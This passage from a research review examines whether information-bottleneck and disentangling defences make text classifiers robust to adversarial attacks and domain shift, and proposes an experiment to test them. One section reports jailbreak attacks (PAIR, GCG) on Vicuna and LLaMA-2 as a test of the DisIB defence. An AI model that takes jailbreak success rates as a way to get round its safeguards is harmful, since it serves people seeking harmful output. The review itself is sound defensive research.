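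Defenders can reply that this is a reason to train on a wider range of changes. FreeLB++ uses no list of synonyms or typos, yet it raised accuracy on AG News from 23.5 to 55.9 per cent under TextBugger, an attack that mixes character edits with word swaps. There is also some evidence that robustness carries over between settings. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) cites OODRobustBench, a benchmark in which adversarial robustness fell sharply on new data and under new kinds of attack. But models that were more robust in the familiar setting were also more robust in the new ones, so improving robustness in training was still worthwhile.

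A second objection is that large models still fail despite very broad training. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) found that many old robustness problems remained even as models grew larger. Brittlebench and later tests found that typos lowered the performance of models from 2025 and 2026, and that size or written reasoning helped only a little. Pretraining text must contain a huge number of typos, so exposure alone evidently doesn't make models robust to them.

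Proponents of this view reply that exposing a model to misspelt text differs from training it to give the same answer with or without the misspellings. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, and after a misspelt passage the likeliest next token may well be another misspelling. That objective doesn't require the model to answer a misspelt question and its clean version the same way, whereas a consistency penalty does. This explanation is plausible, and the gains from paraphrase training support it. But those gains are mostly for small models and for rephrasing, so they don't show how much the same training would reduce the drop in performance that typos cause in the largest models.

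## Where the views part and what would decide between them

Each view has at least one experiment in which its remedy raised accuracy, so the disagreement is mostly about what caused the rise. Some published tables compare a version that only uses compression with one that also disentangles, so readers can roughly estimate how much each contributes to the gain. That estimate is more trustworthy if the gain holds against an attacker who knows the defence and if the researchers trained the competing methods properly.

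### How much of the gain comes from disentangling

On film reviews attacked with PWWS, Wu and colleagues raised a convolutional network's accuracy by 22.1 points. VIB alone raised it by 18.0 points, or 81 per cent of that gain. On AG News under TextFooler, DisIB scored 60.0 points higher than BERT, and the plain bottleneck scored 52.8 points higher, or 88 per cent of DisIB's gain. Compression accounts for a different share of the gain in other comparisons from the same papers. The last column of the table gives the compression-only gain as a share of the full gain. GA is an attack that uses a genetic algorithm to search for damaging synonyms.

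| Test | No defence | Compression only | With disentangling | Share from compression (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional network, PWWS | 18.1 | 36.1 | 40.2 | 81 |
| AG News, bag of words, GA | 58.3 | 64.5 | 72.1 | 45 |
| AG News, BERT, TextFooler | 18.0 | 70.8 | 78.0 | 88 |
| MR, BERT, DeepWordBug | 18.8 | 28.9 | 49.6 | 33 |
| IMDB, BERT, PWWS | 1.8 | 53.2 | 46.8 | 114 |
| Yelp to Amazon, sentiment | 87.4 | 88.5 | 89.8 | 46 |
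| Newswire to medical text, parts of speech | 90.12 | 90.85 | 91.43 | 56 |

Wu and colleagues report 21 comparisons under attack. VIB alone accounts for 75 per cent of the total gain across them, and for more than half of the gain in every comparison but one. In the 16 comparisons that Xu and colleagues made with BERT, the plain bottleneck accounts for 74 per cent of the total gain. The close agreement is partly luck, since the two papers used different networks and different penalties, but about three quarters is a fair summary of both.

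The main exception under attack is MR, where the bottleneck gives only 38 per cent of DisIB's gain across the four attacks. Domain shift is another exception. On three of Wu and colleagues' five domain pairs (names, translation and sentiment), adding the total-correlation penalty raised the score by more than VIB had. These gains were small. On sentiment, the penalty added 1.3 points, or about 39 of some 3,000 Amazon reviews, and nobody repeated the runs.

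VIB's share is smaller in new domains, possibly because part of its gain under attack comes from noise that misleads the attacker. That part of the gain would disappear when there is no attacker.

The "compression" share also includes effects other than compression. Wu and colleagues describe plain VIB as mapping an input to multiple representations, so their VIB scores may already include the benefit of several heads. VIB's penalty also somewhat discourages dependence over the dataset, an effect that should arguably be credited to disentangling. But the total-correlation penalty is zero as printed, so it is unclear what produced the remaining quarter.

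As printed, the penalty in the L2 version of the method pulls the representations together. Yet this version beat VIB on all five domain pairs, and on sentiment it gained 1.8 points, compared with 2.4 for the full method. If the code matched the formula, a penalty that does the opposite of disentangling can produce most of that improvement.

Testing a network with several heads and no penalty would help settle this. Wu and colleagues' sweep of the L2 penalty includes a row with the penalty set to zero, which should report results for that network. But its four scores (one clean and three under attack) match those of the undefended baseline to the last decimal place. Two different networks are unlikely to match so exactly, so the row is probably a copy of the baseline.

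The comparison between DisIB and the plain bottleneck has a similar problem, because they differ in more than disentanglement. DisIB also drops the direct penalty on information about the input and uses strong noise of a fixed size. DisIB without its second branch is a fairer comparison for full DisIB. Under attack on SST-2, this version averaged 34.9 per cent, compared with 31.9 for the plain bottleneck and about 37.4 for full DisIB. So a little over half of DisIB's lead over the bottleneck on this dataset remains without disentanglement. No comparable figures exist for MR, where the lead is largest.

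Nobody measured whether the penalties made the parts less dependent. Wu and colleagues give no estimate of total correlation after training. Xu and colleagues show a two-dimensional map of DisIB's robust vectors for 520 MR reviews, in which positive and negative reviews are clearly separated. This is evidence that the model classifies sentiment well, but it doesn't show how much information the robust and non-robust vectors share.

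### Noise and attacks designed for the defence

A bottleneck's gains vary a great deal from one test to another. Zhang and colleagues' bottleneck raised accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler from 5.6 to 21.1 per cent when the attack could change any number of words. When Zhao and Mao tested VIBERT on the same dataset and attack, it scored 5.6 per cent and BERT scored 4.4. VIBERT adds no noise when it predicts. If Zhang and colleagues' bottleneck does, the difference would fit the suspicion that noise produces much of the gain. But Zhao and Mao used a weaker penalty, with β at 0.01 or less where Zhang and colleagues used 0.1, which could also explain the difference.

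AdvFooler gives an idea of how much noise alone can improve robustness, because it adds noise to every layer of a trained classifier without retraining it. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* reports that this raised BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 36.8 to 50.1 per cent on AG News and from 11.9 to 49.1 per cent on IMDB. Clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 and 0.2 points respectively. On IMDB, BERT trained with InfoBERT's method reached only 25.3 per cent under attack, and adding noise to that model raised its accuracy to 51.7 per cent.

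Adding noise leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, so the classifier has not learned better features. The paper proves that, under small noise, each word's measured importance is a random number centred on its true importance, so an attacker who averaged over repeated queries would recover the true ranking. The paper lists this kind of attacker among its limitations and leaves testing against it to future work.

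These figures don't transfer directly to bottlenecks. AdvFooler worked best with noise in all layers, and noise in an early layer helped more than noise in a late one. The bottleneck and DisIB add noise later still, after the language model. However, DisIB's noise is very strong, and its effect depends on how large the robust vectors are.

Researchers call an attack adaptive if someone designs it after the defence is fully specified, using everything they know about it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats such a test as a necessary part of proposing a defence. The attacker may exploit any knowledge of the defence but must stay within the agreed limits, such as the share of words to alter. Against a noisy model, the obvious adaptation is to average. With access to the model's internals, an attacker draws the noise n times and uses the mean gradient,

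(1/n) × Σ ∇L(x, ei),

where ei is the noise in draw i and L is the model's loss.

Even researchers who try adaptive attacks often use weak ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues studied thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, most of them for image classifiers. Nearly all the original papers had included some adaptive test, but Tramèr and colleagues still lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences substantially, mostly with attacks simpler than the original ones. One defence relied on diversity within an ensemble, which is close to the idea of several heads that fail separately. The earlier *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combining several weak defences gave little more protection than each alone against an attacker who knew about them.

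That is a poor record, but it mostly concerns images, where an attacker can use gradients to guide tiny changes in colour. An attacker who must swap whole words has fewer options, so a text defence might hold up better. Tramèr and colleagues also say that some of the ideas they defeated may have merit in another form.

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, which re-tested bottlenecks on images, is more directly relevant. It attacked VIB models of handwritten digits from several random starting points, and with enough restarts the models' accuracy fell to zero. On photographs, the strongest attacks reduced undefended networks to zero accuracy, while one bottleneck network reached 15.8 per cent. Other bottleneck networks with the same settings but different random seeds did much worse. Some of the protection may therefore be real, though unreliable.

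The same paper includes a toy problem that tests the reasoning behind compression. The label is 1 or −1. One feature ranges from −10 to 10, and its sign always matches the label. A second feature ranges only from −1 to 1, and its sign matches the label 90 per cent of the time. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the sign of the first feature, a single bit that is enough to predict the label and hard for an attacker to reverse. The trained VIB classifier also used the second feature, which an attacker could exploit with a shift of 1. The researchers could not explain why. At least in this case, the penalty on information did not make the classifier rely only on the robust feature.

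Neither text method that separates robust from non-robust features has been tested against an adaptive attack. Zhao and Mao ran six standard attacks with their default settings. Xu and colleagues ran four, plus the gradient-based A2T on MR. Under A2T, DisIB scored 56.8 per cent, the bottleneck 50.5 and DTRL 47.9. This is useful evidence that DisIB's lead doesn't depend on one style of attack. But A2T made only about 22 queries per review against DisIB, compared with 169 for TextFooler, and Xu and colleagues do not report averaging over the noise.

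Reporting accuracy separately for each attack also overstates robustness, because a real attacker can try them all. Suppose one attack fools a model on reviews 1 to 40 out of 100 and another on reviews 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves 60 per cent accuracy, but together they leave 30. DisIB's accuracy on AG News ranges from 69.3 to 80.6 per cent over four attacks. If all four used the same articles, its accuracy against an attacker who tried all four could be from about 21 to 69 per cent.

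Noise can also make a model look worse than it is. An attack usually stops as soon as one query returns the wrong label. If noise alone flips the label once in 1,000 queries, an attack with 2,000 queries has an 86 per cent chance of at least one flip, even if it has found nothing harmful. In one experiment, AdvFooler addressed this by classifying each supposedly successful text five more times and taking the majority label. Without such a check, a comparison of noisy and noise-free models can be wrong in either direction.

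### Whether the comparisons are sound

The papers disagree about how well the same methods perform. On unaltered MR reviews, InfoBERT scores 88.4 per cent in Zhao and Mao's tests but 68.4 in those of Xu and colleagues. Attack settings can't explain the gap because these reviews were not attacked. On unaltered IMDB reviews, Xu and colleagues got only 78.6 per cent with InfoBERT, while Zhang and colleagues got 91.9. InfoBERT's scores on unaltered AG News and SST-2 text were normal in Xu and colleagues' tests, so their training probably went badly on MR and IMDB, perhaps because the recommended settings did not suit those datasets.

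Xu and colleagues report that with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the plain bottleneck classified 43.5 per cent of clean AG News articles correctly, against about 95 per cent for InfoBERT and DisIB. The plain bottleneck had barely learned the task, so DisIB's 74-point lead over it under the TextFooler attack is not evidence for disentangling.

Under DeepWordBug on MR, DTRL scores 35.0 per cent in its own paper but 20.4 in the DisIB paper. A harsher attack is an unlikely cause, because undefended BERT did slightly better in the DisIB paper (18.8 against 15.3 per cent). DTRL's gain over BERT therefore fell from 19.7 points to 1.6. Choosing the best model on the test set would have inflated the DTRL paper's figure somewhat, and the DisIB paper may have used a different batch size or built the attacked examples differently. But on SST-2 under TextFooler, the two papers agree almost exactly,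 at 17.8 and 17.7 per cent.

InfoBERT has five published scores on AG News under TextFooler, including one from the DiffuseDef paper and one from the comparison that introduced FreeLB++, both discussed earlier.

| Study | BERT | InfoBERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 9.1 | 65.0 | 55.9 |
| DiffuseDef | 10.2 | 35.5 | 25.3 |
| FreeLB++ comparison | 19.1 | 31.8 | 12.7 |
| *Fooling the Textual Fooler* | 36.8 | 47.5 | 10.7 |
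| Xu and colleagues | 18.0 | 28.2 | 10.2 |

The gains in the last three rows are similar, although the scores differ by up to 19 points. Much of that difference probably comes from the strength of the attack, which affects both models. The gain of 55.9 points remains unexplained. A weak attack cannot be the reason, because Zhang and colleagues' BERT score is the lowest of the five.

Studies can report different results even when they follow the same guidelines. The AdvFooler paper adopts those of the FreeLB++ comparison, yet its undefended BERT scores almost twice as high as in that comparison. Its list of settings repeats the limit on altered words and omits the required similarity between the original and altered texts. A stricter similarity requirement would leave the attack fewer substitutes, which could explain the difference.

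These problems affect some parts of the earlier division of gains more than others. The plain bottleneck seems to have trained properly with BERT in the DisIB paper. Its scores under TextFooler are within about five points of those Zhang and colleagues had published on AG News and IMDB, and close to their score without a cap on SST-2. Its training on MR is less certain, because Xu and colleagues ran competing methods with their developers' recommended settings, and Zhang and colleagues had never tested MR, so there were none for it. Disentangling also appears to help most on MR. The bottleneck's clean accuracy on MR was fine, at 84.2 per cent, but a different β or width might have narrowed the gap.

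### Large language models

Wu and colleagues and Zhao and Mao tested nothing larger than BERT-sized models. Xu and colleagues tested DisIB against jailbreaks on the larger Vicuna and LLaMA-2, which have 7 billion parameters, using the language model in place of the encoder and its output layer in place of the classifier. Both models are several generations older than those in Brittlebench.

The test also covered only jailbreaks, not typos or new domains. Under PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the harmful request, DisIB cut the success rate on Vicuna from 88 to 78 per cent, and the plain bottleneck cut it to 84. On LLaMA-2, the rate was 18 per cent both with no defence and with the plain bottleneck, and 14 with DisIB. Across PAIR and GCG, the success rate was lower with DisIB than with the plain bottleneck in all four comparisons, by two to six points.

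Every success rate in this experiment is an even number, which would fit a test with 50 prompts. If so, a four-point lead is a difference of only two prompts, which could easily be due to chance. Vicuna did answer more harmless questions with DisIB than with the bottleneck, 98 per cent against 94.

The classifier results may not carry over to current models. A sentiment classifier can safely discard spelling, since it only has to output one of two labels. A general assistant may have to quote a misspelt name, fix the typos in an email or edit code where spacing matters. If training removed spelling from its representation, it would fail at these tasks. A disentangled representation could in principle keep spelling in a separate part and use it only when necessary, which is an advantage over plain compression. But DisIB and DTRL discard the non-robust part before predicting, so they lose that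 advantage.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A single experiment could answer the questions about shares and stronger attacks if every network had the same language model, the same total size of z and comparable noise. Ten kinds of network would cover the main explanations:

- **Plain:** one representation and ordinary training.
- **Heads:** five representations with a head each, and no penalty. The heads need a hidden layer, because linear heads amount to one ordinary classifier.
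- **Bottleneck:** five heads and the VIB penalty.
- **Global penalty:** the bottleneck network, plus a penalty on dependence over all texts.
- **Within-label penalty:** the bottleneck network, plus a penalty on dependence among texts with the same label.
- **Placebo penalty:** the same as the within-label network, except that a coin flip decides which pairs the discriminator learns to call real. This adds the same computation but carries no information about dependence.
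- **Augmentation:** ordinary training with attacked texts added.
- **Two branches:** augmentation plus a second branch that learns to recognise attacked text, as in DTRL.
- **Separated branches:** the same, plus DTRL's discriminator.
- **Adversarial training:** FreeLB++.

The experimenter should adjust the noise in each network until repeated predictions for the same clean text vary equally in all ten. Using the same size of noise everywhere would not be enough, because a network can make the noise negligible by enlarging its vectors. Each network should then classify the test texts twice, once with noise and once from the mean of z, as the re-test of image bottlenecks did.

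The attacks should start with random typos in 5 per cent of words, followed by TextFooler, DeepWordBug and PWWS under the same limits. PWWS should not be used in any training. Each search should run again with every query repeated 25 times to average over the noise, and with a query limit 25 times as high. A gradient attack should also average over the noise, as *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* recommends. An attack should count as successful only if most of 11 fresh predictions on the altered text are wrong. The main score should be accuracy against the most effective attack on each text.

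Better tests of domain shift would train on Amazon reviews and test on sentences from film reviews or on tweets, or train on SNLI and test on MNLI. Amazon to Yelp is a poor choice because plain training loses so little accuracy there. A fourth pair should correlate product with sentiment, with mostly praise for books and complaints about kettles in training and the reverse in the test. The experimenter should choose all settings using only source data, and should also train plain networks on each of the three natural target domains to measure how much of any drop occurs because the target text is harder.

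The DisIB ablation gives a rough idea of how many runs this needs. Two versions that should have been equivalent differed by 2.0 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.4 points per run. The standard error of a difference between two networks is then 2.0 points with one run of each and 0.6 with ten. Ten runs would therefore clearly show a benefit of 2.5 points, as in that ablation, but a single run could not distinguish it from noise. Training ten networks ten times each, on three training sets and with two language models (BERT and a recent open-weight model of about 4 billion parameters), takes 600 runs, plus 60 for the target domains. Starting with BERT alone would halve the number of runs and avoid most of the computation.

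The views predict different results:

| View | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| A representation should keep less of its input | The bottleneck beats heads alone by a wide margin, and keeps its lead when attacks average out the noise |
| One representation should become several independent ones | Both dependence penalties beat the placebo, and networks with less dependence are more robust |
| Non-robust features must be split off | Separated branches beat unseparated ones, including under PWWS |
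| Features interfere inside the model | The most robust networks have the least harmful overlap between features, whichever penalty they used |
| Independence is the wrong aim | The global penalty does worse than the within-label one, especially on books and kettles |
| Training data and procedure matter more | Adversarial training leads under attack, and nothing beats plain training by more than about a point in new domains |

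If noise explains most of the published gains, the bottleneck's advantage should shrink towards zero when attacks average over the noise or the network predicts from the mean representation rather than a random sample.

The share of the accuracy gain due to disentangling is the within-label network's lead over the placebo, divided by its lead over the plain network. Suppose the plain network scores 16 per cent against averaging attacks, the placebo 30 and the within-label network 33. Disentangling then accounts for 3 of the 17 points gained, or about 18 per cent. This assumes that the penalty reduced the dependence between the parts within each label. A new discriminator, trained only after the networks are finished, should measure how much of that dependence remains. If accuracy rose but dependence did not fall, something other than disentangling caused the gain.
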